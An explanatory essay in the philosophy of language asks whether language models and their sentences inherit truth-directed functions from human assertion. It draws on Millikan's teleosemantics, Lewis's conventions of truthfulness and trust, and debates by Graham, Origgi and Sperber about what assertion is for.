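# Whether language models inherit truth-directed functions from human language

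## How copied things come to have functions

Since the 1980s, several philosophers have defended the idea that words, sentences and beliefs have functions in much the same sense as hearts and kidneys do, and that these functions come from history. A heart is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood. Likewise, an assertion is supposed to convey something true because earlier assertions did so often enough for people to keep making and believing them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge quantities of human writing and produce similar sentences. This raises the question, in the philosophy of language and mind, of whether a model and its sentences inherit this function from human language or have only the functions that training or a company gave them.

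A geography teacher writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" on a worksheet. Later, a pupil asks a chatbot about Australia, and it produces the same sentence. These are two tokens, or individual occurrences, of one sentence. Both are true, and the pupil could use either to label a map. The teacher's token seems to be there to give pupils a true belief about Australia, and we can cite the teacher's purpose as evidence. It is harder to identify a purpose behind the chatbot's token. If that token is also supposed to inform its reader, something else must explain why, whether the long history of the words, the way the model came to produce them, or the plans of the company that built it.

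Philosophers use the term "proper function" for what a thing is supposed to do because earlier things of its kind did it and people or nature reproduced or kept them for doing it. A proper function is truth-directed if the thing performs it only when what it represents is true.

### Sentences, inner states and whole systems

A truth-directed function might belong to the sentence a model produces, to a state inside the model, or to the model as a whole, considered as a device for answering questions. If the model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the internal state would be a pattern of numerical activity that represents this fact and helps produce the answer. Sentences and whole devices can have such functions even when no internal state does. For example, a printed almanac's sentences inform readers, and its publisher made the whole book for reference, but no part of the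 book is in a state that resembles believing. So evidence that a model's sentences have a truth-directed function would leave open whether anything inside the model has one.

The inner states matter most to the question of whether a model believes anything. A theory of belief has to explain what makes a belief false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. Paper caused the mental state, but the state is mistaken because it is about a cat. Causes alone can't explain the mistake, since a state that paper sometimes causes might instead be about cats-or-paper, and then it would be correct. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by the functions of the systems that make and use it. These functions come from the systems'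 history and set the standard for whether the representation is correct. On these theories, the state is about cats because the relevant parts of the brain are supposed to produce it when cats are present and respond to it as one responds to cats.

In teleosemantics, a belief's relation to truth comes from its function. Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* gives the example of a person who wants coffee and believes there is coffee in the mug. The belief leads the person to drink, which usually satisfies the desire only if the mug contains coffee. Part of the function of beliefs is to help satisfy desires, and being true is part of how they ordinarily do this. If no state inside a model had a function of this general kind, a teleosemanticist would have no grounds for calling any of its states a false belief, and therefore no grounds for calling any of them a belief. Philosophers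 who reject teleosemantics would use other criteria.

### How a model learns to produce sentences

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model receives passages from a large body of mostly human writing and learns to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. Given "Canberra is the capital of", it computes a probability for every piece that could follow. The training program checks which piece the writer used and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would give that piece a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the writer's continuation, which is about 0.51 if "Australia" had a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 if it had 0.99. This measure does not depend on whether the continuation is true. If the passage had come from a careless essay that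 said "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the same procedure would have made that false sentence more probable.

The text comes without notes on what its words refer to. Grindrod (2024) emphasises in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that at this stage a model has access, in the first instance, only to how words are distributed across texts. Current models build an internal description of each word from the words around it, so "capital" gets a different description in a sentence about Canberra than in one about banking. In post-training, developers adjust the model further using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, or automatic checks, such as a comparison with a known solution. An automatic check can reward correctness directly, whereas a human rating rewards what the rater liked, whether or not it was true.

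A chatbot's sentence is shaped by centuries of English use, the model's training to predict text, and later training to correct its output. To say which of these histories could give the sentence a function, we need a theory of how histories give things functions.

### What makes one thing a copy of another

The most detailed theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she starts by supposing that a piece of language normally keeps spreading only because it serves some stable function, as the parts of organisms do. Much of her first chapter is about the simpler notion of a copy, which she calls a reproduction.

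For B to be a reproduction of A, B must share some specific feature with A. A law at work in the situation must also explain why they share it, and under that law a difference in A would have caused B to differ. Two pebbles on a beach can resemble each other without meeting this second condition. A photocopy meets it, because a blot on the original would have appeared on the copy. The law need hold only for some features and over some range of possible differences. For example, a pupil who copies "Canberra" from the worksheet reproduces the teacher's spelling but probably not the slant of the teacher's handwriting.

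Two stock examples from the literature on meaning, both discussed by Grindrod, show how the condition applies. In the first, from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace a line shaped like the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned". No change in how earlier people wrote those words would have altered the ant's path, so the line reproduces nothing. The second is a parrot whose trainer has taught it to utter a sentence. A change in the trainer's words would have changed the parrot's sounds, so the parrot reproduces at least the sounds. Millikan's definition therefore distinguishes two cases that philosophers often mention together as examples of words without meaning. It is disputed whether a language model's output stands in the right relation to the writing it learned from.

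Millikan's *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, an essay on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, holds that people copy a practice when they learn it by instruction as well as when they imitate it, and that they may do so without noticing. For example, people learn the customary distance to keep from someone in conversation without realizing that they have learned it. The essay also distinguishes an act's form from its history of copying. A raised hand at a meeting may be a vote or a request to speak, depending on which earlier hand-raisings it was copied from. Similarly, the English verb "die" and the German article "die" are different words with the same spelling.

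Millikan uses the term "first-order reproductively established family" for a set of items that resemble one another because they come, by repeated copying, from the same models. The teacher's "Canberra" belongs to one. It has a lineage, a chain of copying that runs back through atlases, newspapers and other people's talk to the early users of the name. If they had settled on "Canberry", the worksheet would have "Canberry" on it. The whole sentence may also have a lineage, since people have written it so often. Most sentences are new and have none, but their words have lineages, and so do the grammatical patterns in which speakers arrange them, including the indicative mood, the form that English uses for statements.

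Hearts belong to another kind of family because they are not copied from one another. A child's heart is not a copy of the mother's in Millikan's sense, since a surgeon's repair to the mother's heart would not appear in the child's. The body copies genes, which help to build hearts. Millikan therefore adds higher-order reproductively established families. Similar items form such a family if members of a single lower family produced them and were supposed to produce items of that sort. Similar items produced by a single device can also form one if the device has the function of making later products match earlier ones, as when an animal repeats a behaviour that has worked. A malformed heart still counts as a member if it came about in roughly the right way. Otherwise, a defective heart could not count as a heart that fails to do its job.

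### The conditions for a direct proper function

With families in place, Millikan can say when a member has a function in its own right, which she calls a direct proper function. Suppose that m belongs to a reproductively established family whose members typically have the character C. Then m has the direct proper function F if it meets these conditions:

1. Some of m's ancestors in the family performed F.
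2. Having C helped to cause these performances, and for that reason C went together with F across a group of things that included those ancestors and also some things without C.
3. That correlation helps to explain why m exists, either because it led to the copying of m or because it explains why the family spread.

For a heart, F is pumping blood and C is the muscular, chambered structure that makes pumping possible. Animals with that structure circulated their blood better than animals without it, which is part of why hearts exist today. Hearts have always made a thumping noise too, but the noise is a by-product that doesn't help explain why hearts exist, so the third condition rules it out as a function. The same kind of test applies to the word "Canberra". If earlier uses directed people's thoughts to a certain city, and people kept using the word because it did so, then directing thoughts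 to that city is its function.

The third condition excludes cases that an older analysis wrongly counts as functions. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample, which Wright later conceded. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him keeps him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, yet nobody would call that its function. Under Millikan's definition it isn't, because no earlier grips led to further grips by letting current through.

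A thing can have a function that it cannot perform, because the conditions for having a function concern its ancestors. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) describes a can opener so defective that no amount of force will make it open a can. It is still for opening cans, which is why people call it a can opener. Saying that a thing is "supposed to" do something compares it with the ancestors that account for its existence, and has no moral force.

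A thing may also perform its function only rarely. Blinking protects the eye, yet most of the things that trigger a blink might never have hit the eye. Millikan, in *The Language - Thought Partnership*, uses the blink to make the general point that a trait needs to succeed only in some critical mass of cases, and that how many depends on how much good a success does and how little harm a failure does. A child whose begging for sweets works one time in ten has enough reason to keep begging. Likewise, if true statements are valuable enough to hearers, the practice of believing statements can survive many false ones, so counting how often people speak truly will not by itself settle what statements are for.

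Things can lose their functions over time. A penguin's flippers evolved from forelimbs that were for flying, but they are no longer for flying. Some philosophers therefore tie a thing's function to its recent history. On this view, a word or grammatical form could lose an old function if the reasons for copying it changed.

Under the historical definition, if scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's organs would have no functions. Its heart would beat, but pumping would not be its function, because nothing in the double came from copying. Many people find this absurd, but Millikan accepts it. She replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like a chemist's definition of water, and not describing how people use the word "function". Common usage may go by appearances, as it does when people take fool's gold for gold. She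 also argues that, in the actual world, nothing as intricate as a working body has ever lacked the right kind of history. Language models make that reply somewhat less secure, because they are intricate and they exist, but their history is unlike that of an organ or a word. One therefore cannot infer their functions simply from how well they work.

### Functions for things that are new

On the account so far, a thing needs ancestors to have a function. But many things that seem to have functions are new, including most sentences and many thoughts. Millikan discusses these cases in her second chapter, using the example of the chameleon.

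Suppose, as Millikan did, that a chameleon changes colour for camouflage. (Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that biologists now think signalling to other chameleons may be part of the purpose.) The mechanism in its skin has the function of producing whatever colour matches the surface underneath, rather than any particular colour. Millikan calls this a relational function. When the chameleon is on a leaf with green and brown blotches, the mechanism temporarily acquires the more specific function of producing green and brown blotches. This is an adapted proper function. It follows from the relational function together with the leaf, which Millikan calls the adaptor.

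The mechanism produced the blotched pattern, and perhaps no chameleon ever had exactly that pattern before. The pattern has no ancestors and so no direct proper function. But the mechanism was supposed to use the pattern to hide the animal from predators, so hiding the animal is also the pattern's function. A derived proper function is one that a thing has because its producer was supposed to achieve some end through it.

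The honey bee gives a fuller case, and one closer to language. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance whose angle and form vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees respond by flying to the place. Suppose that one day the nectar lies to the southeast. Following Roloff, one can set out the functions like this:

| Function of the dance-producing mechanism | The same function on this occasion | Function of the dance itself |
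|---|---|---|
| Produce a dance that corresponds to the place of the nectar | Produce this particular dance | None, since the dance is the product |
| Make other bees fly to the nectar | Make them fly southeast | Make them fly southeast |
| Bring nectar into the hive | Bring nectar into the hive | Bring nectar into the hive |

Roloff adds a second reason to say that the dance has a function. Described by its rule of construction, without its particular direction, the dance belongs to the higher-order family of correctly formed bee dances. That family has its own direct function, which is to send bees wherever the form of the dance indicates. Similarly, a new English sentence takes its words and grammar from old families, while the particular combination depends on the occasion.

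Justin Garson regards derived functions as a clumsy repair to the core theory, added to give functions to things it had left without any. He and David Papineau have proposed a wider theory that doesn't require copying. On this theory, if some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, then doing it is their function, even if nothing ever reproduces them. Their main example is the brain, where some connections between nerve cells survive and others disappear. Roloff answers that derived functions are not a repair, because they follow immediately from relational functions, which are ordinary direct functions. For example, if people have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they encounter, then a person who encounters the word "democracy" forms a concept whose function is to collect information about democracies, even though no ancestor ever had that concept.

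The two theories often agree about the functions of nerve cells, though for different reasons. They may not agree about a language model, in which training adjusts and keeps internal numbers without copying them from anywhere. On Garson and Papineau's theory, this might be enough to create new functions, provided that the adjusting and keeping amount to selection within a population. On Millikan's theory, the answer depends first on whether the training process has functions of its own to pass on, and it may well have some. Millikan holds that artifacts have as proper functions whatever their makers intended them to do. On this view, a company that builds a model to answer questions truthfully gives the whole system a truth-directed function, whether or not its sentences or inner states have one.

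### How truth comes into it

A heart has a function but doesn't represent anything. According to Millikan, the bee dance is a representation because of how it performs its function. It brings bees to nectar by corresponding to the nectar's location under a fixed rule. If something disturbs this correspondence, the dance is false in the same plain sense that a signpost can be, and the bees fly in the wrong direction and find nothing.

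Besides the rule, this account needs a producer, which makes the representation, and a consumer, which responds to it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* discusses a simple example, vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. The leopard call is true when running into a tree is the right response for the monkeys' survival, that is, when a leopard is nearby. The consumer's response determines what the call represents, so a lasting change in that response would eventually change the call's meaning.

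The phrase "only when true" needs a qualification. Kingsbury imagines someone who wrongly expects rain, takes an umbrella, and stays dry under the spray from a burst water pipe. The false belief has helped to satisfy the desire, but only by luck. Millikan's theory refers to what she calls the Normal explanation, the account of how things of this type have historically performed their function. In that account, the belief leads to dryness because rain is coming. True beliefs do not guarantee success either, since a person tied to a railway track may have only true beliefs about the approaching train. A truth-directed function is therefore one that a thing performs in the historically Normal way only when it represents truly, although truth may not be sufficient for success and may occasionally be unnecessary.

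Beliefs that seem to help because they are false are a harder case for the theory. People who slightly overrate their own abilities tend to be happier and to cope better with stress. If the tendency to overrate oneself evolved, some beliefs seem to have a function to which truth is irrelevant. Kingsbury thinks Millikan can answer this objection, because beliefs get their functions from general belief-forming mechanisms and their contents partly from the concepts that compose them. The case still shows that selection can favor useful beliefs over true ones. Training that rewards answers people like could similarly favor pleasing answers over true ones.

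### Two functions in a single lie

On Millikan's theory, a sentence token can have two functions at once. Its direct proper function comes from the lineage of its words and grammar, and its derived proper function comes from the speaker's intention. The two agree in honest talk but conflict in a lie. For example, a quiz contestant who knows the right answer might whisper to a rival, "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The indicative form, at least as Millikan usually describes it, has the direct function of giving the hearer a true belief, but the contestant intends the sentence to give the rival a false one. If the rival believes it, the sentence performs its derived function and fails to perform its direct one.

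In her essay on Strawson, Millikan imagines someone who sets a booby trap above a door and tells another person, "Open the door." The speaker does not care whether the door opens as long as the trap goes off. The imperative form still has the function of getting the hearer to open the door, and the speaker's words keep that function along with the one her intention gives them. Words can also have two functions without any malice, as when an actor speaks a line or a foreigner picks the wrong word. Millikan thinks sarcasm is different. A person who says in a flat voice that the lecture was thrilling has not told anybody that it was thrilling, perhaps because the sarcastic manner is itself a conventional device that overrides the usual one.

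Millikan describes the function of indicatives in two slightly different ways. In *The Language - Thought Partnership*, it is to produce true beliefs in hearers. In the essay on Strawson, it is to produce belief in the proposition, and truth matters only as the reason hearers go on believing. On the second wording, the quiz contestant's sentence fulfils its conventional function once the rival believes it. The conventional function would then not be strictly truth-directed, although it would still depend on most talk being honest. Which wording fits human assertion better is a substantial question about language.

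On either wording, the conventional function does not depend on the speaker's intentions, so a liar cannot remove it by intending something else. This suggests that a sentence might have the function even when nobody intended anything by it, as long as its words and grammar really do belong to the old families. Much of the case for inheritance by language models depends on whether that inference is sound.

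### Stabilizing functions and convention

A form of words stays in use because it sometimes gets speakers the response they want and sometimes benefits the hearers who respond. Otherwise, speakers would stop using it or hearers would stop responding to it. Millikan calls an effect the form's stabilizing function if it gives speakers reason to use the form again and hearers reason to respond in the same way again. She compares this process to how a bird's song and the response of other birds of its species evolve to fit each other, with learning in place of natural selection. The stabilizing function of imperatives is to get hearers to comply, which sometimes benefits the hearers too, if only because it pleases the speaker. The stabilizing function of questions is to elicit true answers. "Hello" also has a stabilizing function, though it is neither true nor false.

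A form can have a stabilizing function that nobody knows about. When a small child calls out "More juice!", a parent comes to believe that the child wants juice, and this effect helps keep the phrase in use. The child may have no concept of belief. For Millikan, the public function of a form comes first, and what a particular speaker intends is a separate matter. She therefore rejects a view that goes back to Paul Grice, on which linguistic meaning rests on speakers' intentions to produce effects in hearers by getting those intentions recognised.

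Millikan's account of convention rests on the same idea. On the standard theory, David Lewis's, a population has a convention when its members regularly conform to some pattern, expect one another to conform, and have reason to conform because the others do, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Lewis took the convention behind a language to be one of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to say only what is true in the language and hearers tend to believe them. In *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), Millikan requires only that people reproduce a pattern and that it spreads partly by weight of precedent, meaning because others have done it before and not because it is better than the alternatives. People need not conform regularly. For example, wearing white is conventional in many tennis clubs, although plenty of members don't and nobody minds.

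Precedent matters because conventional forms are arbitrary in relation to what they do. Another string of letters would have named the city as well as "Canberra" does if it had spread in the same way. Swimming also passes from person to person, but it isn't a convention, because water and the human body largely determine its form. Some skills fall in between, such as violin playing. Rival schools hand down different techniques, each of which affects the sound slightly, but the schools achieve about the same result overall.

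When the pattern involves two people, it covers what both of them do. One such pattern consists of a speaker making a statement and a hearer coming to believe it. Speakers would not keep making statements if hearers never believed them. Millikan can therefore call it conventional for hearers to believe what speakers tell them, even though belief is not under their control. Hearers have learned to move from particular words to a particular belief because other speakers of the language do, and if the others had moved to a different belief, hearers would have too. The same pupils bring this habit to the teacher's sentence about Canberra and to the chatbot's.

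However, a convention need not have a function, even one with a long history. Millikan allows that people reproduce some patterns blindly, out of habit or for display. Precedent can explain why English speakers use one form of words for statements rather than another, but not why they have kept making statements and believing them. That explanation has to come from what speakers and hearers gained from the practice, and it supports a truth-directed function only if the practice continued partly because hearers got the truth.

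## Whether human assertion has the function of conveying truths

A language model can inherit a truth-directed function from human language only if human language has one. Several philosophers argue that it does, because people would have stopped making statements if hearers had never learned anything true from them. Others think people have kept making statements because statements show what speakers mean, or because they give speakers influence over others.

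### What might have the function

The word "Canberra" directs people's thoughts to a certain city even in questions, orders and false statements, so it can perform its function without appearing in a true sentence. The indicative (or declarative) mood is a better candidate for a truth-directed function, since English speakers mostly use it to say how things are.

Asserting is an act, distinct from using the indicative mood. A novelist writes thousands of indicative sentences without asserting them, while a witness who nods when a lawyer asks whether the car was red has asserted that it was. The philosopher Mitchell Green suggests that kinds of speech act develop as institutions that help speakers achieve social aims, and that culture shapes them more than genes do. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for the whole practice in which people tell one another things and hearers decide whom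 to believe.

Whether language models inherit the function of conveying truths depends partly on whether it belongs to the indicative mood, to acts of asserting, or to the practice of testimony. If the mood has it, copying sentences might be enough to pass it on. If acts of asserting have it, a copied sentence would have it only when somebody or something asserts that sentence. If the practice of testimony has it, it may depend on hearers' habits and on the penalties for lying, neither of which is part of a sentence.

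### Why people keep making statements

In 1973 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady imagined a community of Martians whose language we can translate. Whenever they tell one another about things out of sight, what they say is false. A Martian would soon have good reasons to ignore such reports. He would find them false whenever he checked, be misled when he acted on them, and hear different speakers contradict one another. He would also know that his own reports were false. Coady concluded that the Martians do not really have a practice of reporting, and that any real practice of reporting must be reliable.

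The philosopher Peter Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, thinks this argument needs another premise and supports a weaker conclusion. The missing premise is that if nobody accepted reports, speakers would have no reason to expect to be believed. Since being believed is a central reason for making reports, speakers would then stop making them. It follows that some reports in any lasting practice are true, but not that most are, because the argument allows that a practice could last with only one true report in three.

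Millikan reasons similarly about the indicative mood. She holds that its stabilizing function, the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it, is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A hearer's false belief sometimes benefits the speaker, and occasionally the hearer too. But if indicative sentences never gave hearers true beliefs, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers, including liars, would have no reason to use them.

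Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, adds that nobody could learn to understand a language if too many of the sentences they heard were false. A toddler whose parents said "That's a dog" about dogs, cups and shoes alike would be unlikely to learn the word "dog". This constraint applies mainly to talk about things the learner can see, so much of what people say about distant places, the past and other people's motives could still be false.

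Some indicative sentences do more than describe. When the person chairing a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence both describes the meeting and ends it. "We don't eat peas with our fingers", said to a child, both describes how people behave and instructs the child to behave that way. So producing true beliefs need not be the only function of the indicative mood.

Graham extends Millikan's reasoning from the indicative mood to the act of asserting. On his definition, an effect is a thing's proper function if the effect benefits the system the thing belongs to and the thing persists because of that benefit. He takes the system to be speakers and hearers together. Assertions give hearers true beliefs, which benefits both speakers and hearers, and this benefit explains why people keep asserting. Unlike Millikan, Graham does not require a history of selection among competing variants.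 The benefit can make the thing persist through any feedback process, including ordinary learning.

All this is inferred from incentives rather than from a record of how assertion developed, and Graham says he does not know which kind of feedback has done most to sustain assertion. Studies of animals give the reasoning some support. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, whom Graham quotes, hold that a signal must on average benefit the animals that respond to it, or they would stop responding.

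### Truthfulness and trust

David Lewis connected language with truth through convention instead of function. In *Convention* (1969), he held that a population uses a language if it has a convention of truthfulness in that language. In "Languages and Language" (1975), he added trust to the convention, a change that Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in *Language Use Without Trust*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the later version. People are truthful in English if they utter an English sentence only when they believe what it means, and trusting in English if they believe what the English sentences they hear mean. As with any convention on Lewis's theory, people's belief that the others are truthful and trusting must give them reason to be so too, and all of this must be common knowledge. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a common interest in communication sustains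 the convention.

On Lewis's account, speakers must have beliefs about other people's beliefs and be able to act for reasons based on them. Millikan's account requires much less of speakers, who don't even need a concept of belief. A speaker with no beliefs about its audience could not be party to Lewis's convention, but Millikan's account of the indicative mood does not rule out such a speaker.

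The two accounts also treat honest mistakes differently. *Convention* and its successor are about what speakers try to do. In the definition that *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes, to be truthful is to try never to utter sentences that are not true. A teacher who says that Sydney is Australia's capital, and believes it, is therefore keeping to the convention, but on Millikan's account the teacher's sentence has failed to perform its function.

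Lewis's theory does not establish that assertion has a truth-directed function. A convention of truthfulness could exist in a community that adopted it yesterday, provided people had the right expectations, but a proper function requires a past in which true statements helped to keep the practice going. A community that has kept such a convention for centuries, because its members want to learn from one another, has the sort of past that could produce a truth-directed function.

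In *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, Schwarz suspects that Lewis's requirement of trust is mostly redundant. If hearers expect speakers to say "It's raining" only when they believe it, the hearers will usually take the sentence as a sign of rain anyway. Trust is indispensable in a functional account, though, because speakers would have no reason to keep saying such things if hearers did not respond.

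### Truth, knowledge and reliability

Some philosophers give assertion a more demanding function. Christoph Kelp argued in *Assertion* (2018) that its function is to generate knowledge in hearers. Kelp and Simion build on this idea in *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), where they argue that a good assertion is one disposed to generate knowledge in others.

The difference matters when a speaker guesses correctly. Suppose a pupil guesses that the capital of Australia is Canberra and tells a friend, who believes it. The friend now has a true belief but, on most accounts of knowledge, does not know what the capital is, because the pupil could easily have said "Sydney". The pupil's assertion has therefore performed its function if that function is to produce true belief, but not if it is to produce knowledge.

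The argument from incentives supports the truth view more directly than the knowledge view, because a friend who has to label a map gains as much from a lucky guess as from an expert's answer. However, people who guess are seldom right for long, so well-informed speakers have probably supplied most of the benefit that keeps hearers listening, which gives knowledge some place in the history too. The question of truth-directedness doesn't require settling this dispute, because nobody can know something false. On either view, an assertion performs its function only when it conveys a truth.

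Something can have a function without performing it reliably. Very few sperm fertilize an egg, although that is their function, whereas a heart has to pump almost continuously to do its job. In *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, Graham applies this contrast to speakers and hearers. According to Graham, assertion has the function of producing true beliefs, but it needs to succeed only often enough. Hearers understand what people tell them and filter out what seems doubtful, and Graham argues that understanding and filtering together have the function of producing true beliefs reliably.

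Children begin to filter what they are told at an early age. In the experiments he describes, 16-month-olds paid more attention to a speaker who called a cup a dog than to speakers who named it correctly, and some 18-month-olds corrected the speaker. By the age of three or four, children tend to prefer information from people who have been right before. These findings suggest that whatever reliability testimony has comes partly from its audience, and so is not a property of the sentences alone, though they don't show why humans developed such filters.

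### Evidence of what a speaker means

Origgi and Sperber (2000), in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, accept Millikan's theory of functions but reject her view of language. They agree that the function of a linguistic form is whatever effect keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it. But they argue that this effect must be a response the form produces reliably, and that statements don't reliably produce belief, because people often understand a statement without believing it.

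The same form can also convey many different things. Origgi and Sperber give an example in which Julia puts cheesecake in front of Henry and says "Eat!" Depending on what they both know about Henry's appetite and manners, she may be giving him permission, encouraging him or ordering him. If Henry had ordered a very thick beer, she might say it as a joke about the beer. On Millikan's view, Henry would have to identify which of many established uses Julia was continuing. Origgi and Sperber object that people would then have to store an enormous number of meanings, and that Millikan does not explain how they would choose among them.

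One proposal is that hearers use words and grammar as evidence of what the speaker means. A person who turns down a dinner invitation by saying "I have eaten" means that they have had enough to eat. If they have had only a peanut, the sentence is literally true, but they are still lying. So even if assertion has the function of conveying truths, those truths are often ones that the speaker means but the sentence does not state.

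Origgi and Sperber also separate understanding from acceptance. Hearers first work out what the speaker means and then decide whether to accept it, with more suspicion towards strangers and competitors than towards friends. If they went straight from hearing a sentence to believing it, they would resemble people under hypnosis, and speakers could deceive them at will. On this account, a linguistic form performs its function once the hearer understands the speaker, whether or not the speaker is telling the truth.

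Graham replies that a thing's function can differ from its reliable effects. Few sperm fertilize an egg, although that is their function, and hearts reliably thump, although thumping is not their function. He adds that a thing can have a chain of functions. A heart circulates nutrients by pumping blood, and it pumps blood by beating. Similarly, an assertion can give a hearer a true belief by providing evidence of what the speaker means, and it may achieve something else by giving the hearer that belief. For example, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar has argued that language evolved to hold social groups together, largely by letting people exchange information about one another.

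Graham's reply is convincing up to a point, since hearers would have little reason to work out what speakers were asserting if they never gained anything by it. But Origgi and Sperber could accept every step of this argument and still deny that the truth-directed function belongs to the words. People use the same words and grammar in jokes, stories and suppositions, which hearers need to understand but not to believe. Understanding therefore explains more of the use of words and grammar than true belief does, while true belief explains why people assert things. On this view, the truth-directed function would belong to the act of asserting, and the function of the words would involve a speaker who means something by them.

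### How often hearers need the truth

Millikan and Graham both say that assertions must convey truths "often enough". A small model, invented here for illustration, gives a sense of how often that might be. Suppose that a hearer gains b by acting on a true report, loses c by acting on a false one, and gets 0 by ignoring reports. If the share of true reports is p, a hearer who relies on all of them gets on average:

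pb − (1 − p)c

The hearer's average gain is greater than 0 when p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 2, relying on reports benefits the hearer on average as long as more than 40% of them are true. The hearer gains an average of 1 per report if 60% are true, and loses an average of 0.5 if 30% are true.

The threshold depends heavily on what is at stake, so no single one applies to assertion in general. Someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom on a stranger's word might have b = 1 and c = 99, and should want 99% of such reports to be true. For a fire alarm the numbers could be reversed, so it would be worth leaving the building even if 98 alarms in 100 were false.

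When hearers can filter out some false reports, a smaller share of all reports has to be true for reliance to benefit them. Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 2, and that the hearer rejects half of the false reports and none of the true ones. Reliance then benefits the hearer if more than 25% of all reports are true, because more than 40% of the reports the hearer accepts are then true. Hearers who are good at spotting falsehoods could therefore benefit from a practice in which a large majority of reports are false.

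The model treats all reports as equally important and assumes that hearers lose nothing by ignoring them. It also assumes that truths always help and falsehoods always hurt, although an exaggerated warning may help a hearer and many truths are useless. It shows when relying on reports would benefit hearers, but a proper function depends on whether reliance did benefit them in the past and whether people kept making assertions for that reason. Most importantly, the model leaves out what speakers gain or lose by making assertions.

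### What speakers gain

Speakers often gain when hearers believe them, whether or not what they say is true. If finding out the truth also takes effort, each speaker does best by leaving that effort to others. The share of true reports could then fall until hearers stopped listening. Graham calls this the stability problem.

The problem comes from research on animal communication. Graham cites 1978 and 1984 papers by the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs as the classic source for the view that animals communicate more to influence others than to inform them. A predator, for example, may lure its prey by imitating the prey's mating signal. If human assertion worked this way, its function would be to make hearers believe whatever suited the speaker.

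Manipulation of this kind tends not to last, since prey that ignore the false signal do better than prey that respond. The signal may then lose its function, acquire another or disappear. Signals can last much longer when both sides benefit from accuracy. Honey bees in a hive, for example, are close relatives with a shared interest in food. Even enemies may share an interest in one piece of information. When a gazelle sees a predator and leaps into the air, it signals that the predator can no longer surprise it, which saves both animals a chase.

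In the human case too, Millikan relies mainly on shared interests. For example, a traveller who wants a friend to collect her from the airport has no reason to lie about when her flight arrives. Sperber and colleagues object that people's interests often overlap but rarely coincide. They put more weight on the vigilance of hearers, who check what they hear against what they already know and ask for reasons.

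Graham adds two ways in which hearers' reactions affect speakers. Speakers caught lying lose the power to influence their hearers later, and gossip spreads the damage to people who never heard the lie. Communities also have a social norm of truth-telling, which they enforce with disapproval and sometimes punishment. Such a norm can change what is in a speaker's interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If betrayal brings shame or a penalty, cooperation can become the better choice. In the same way, a speaker who would gain from a lie may tell the truth to avoid disgrace.

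These mechanisms reduce manipulation but don't eliminate it. In a passage that Graham quotes, Sperber argues that manipulating others is one of the effects that make testimony adaptive. If so, many false beliefs result from communication working normally, and deceiving people may also be a function of assertion.

Whether conveying truths is a function of human assertion depends partly on whose benefit counts. Graham's definition counts benefits to speakers and hearers together, and deception normally benefits only the speaker. If only the speaker's benefit counted, getting hearers to believe things, whether true or false, would qualify as a function of assertion. But deception depends on truth, since people would have no reason to make or believe statements if none were true. They would still have reason to do both if nobody lied. This is a good reason to accept conveying truths as a function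 of assertion, though not to think it is the only one.

### Lies, advertising, mistakes and fiction

A single lie does not change what assertion is for, but widespread lying eventually might, by making it no longer worthwhile to believe people. Hearers would first have to notice the lying and stop believing, and speakers would have to keep using the same forms of words for some other reason.

The indicative may already have lost its truth-directed function in some advertising. Hardly anyone believes a café sign that says "The best coffee in the world", yet owners keep putting up such signs. Belief can't be what sustains this use of the indicative, so perhaps the signs persist because they attract attention. But customers do believe a sign that says a coffee costs three pounds, and they would complain if it were false. The indicative could therefore lose its truth-directed function in one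 kind of talk and keep it in others.

A speaker who makes an honest mistake can follow the rules for making statements even though the statement fails to perform its function. Graham (2019) roughly stated the norm of truth-telling as one that people should not provide false or misleading information. In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) argues that the norm people actually enforce requires neither knowledge nor truth. A teacher who gives pupils a population figure from a reputable but faulty atlas may have followed that norm, but the statement has still failed to give them a true belief. So we cannot judge whether an assertion has performed its function by whether the speaker deserves blame.

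According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to States of Affairs*, sentences can have a function of matching the facts if enough past sentences were true or nearly true, and if this success helps to explain why people kept producing them. Nearly true sentences may be good enough because they can still be useful. For example, a farmer who calls a field square when one side is slightly longer than the others has probably told the buyer what the buyer needed to know.

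Fiction is a harder case. Novelists don't try to make readers believe their stories, and readers don't believe them, but nothing has gone wrong. People have told stories for a very long time, mostly in the indicative. If they kept doing so because they enjoyed it, then by Millikan's standards the indicative in stories has a function that doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true.

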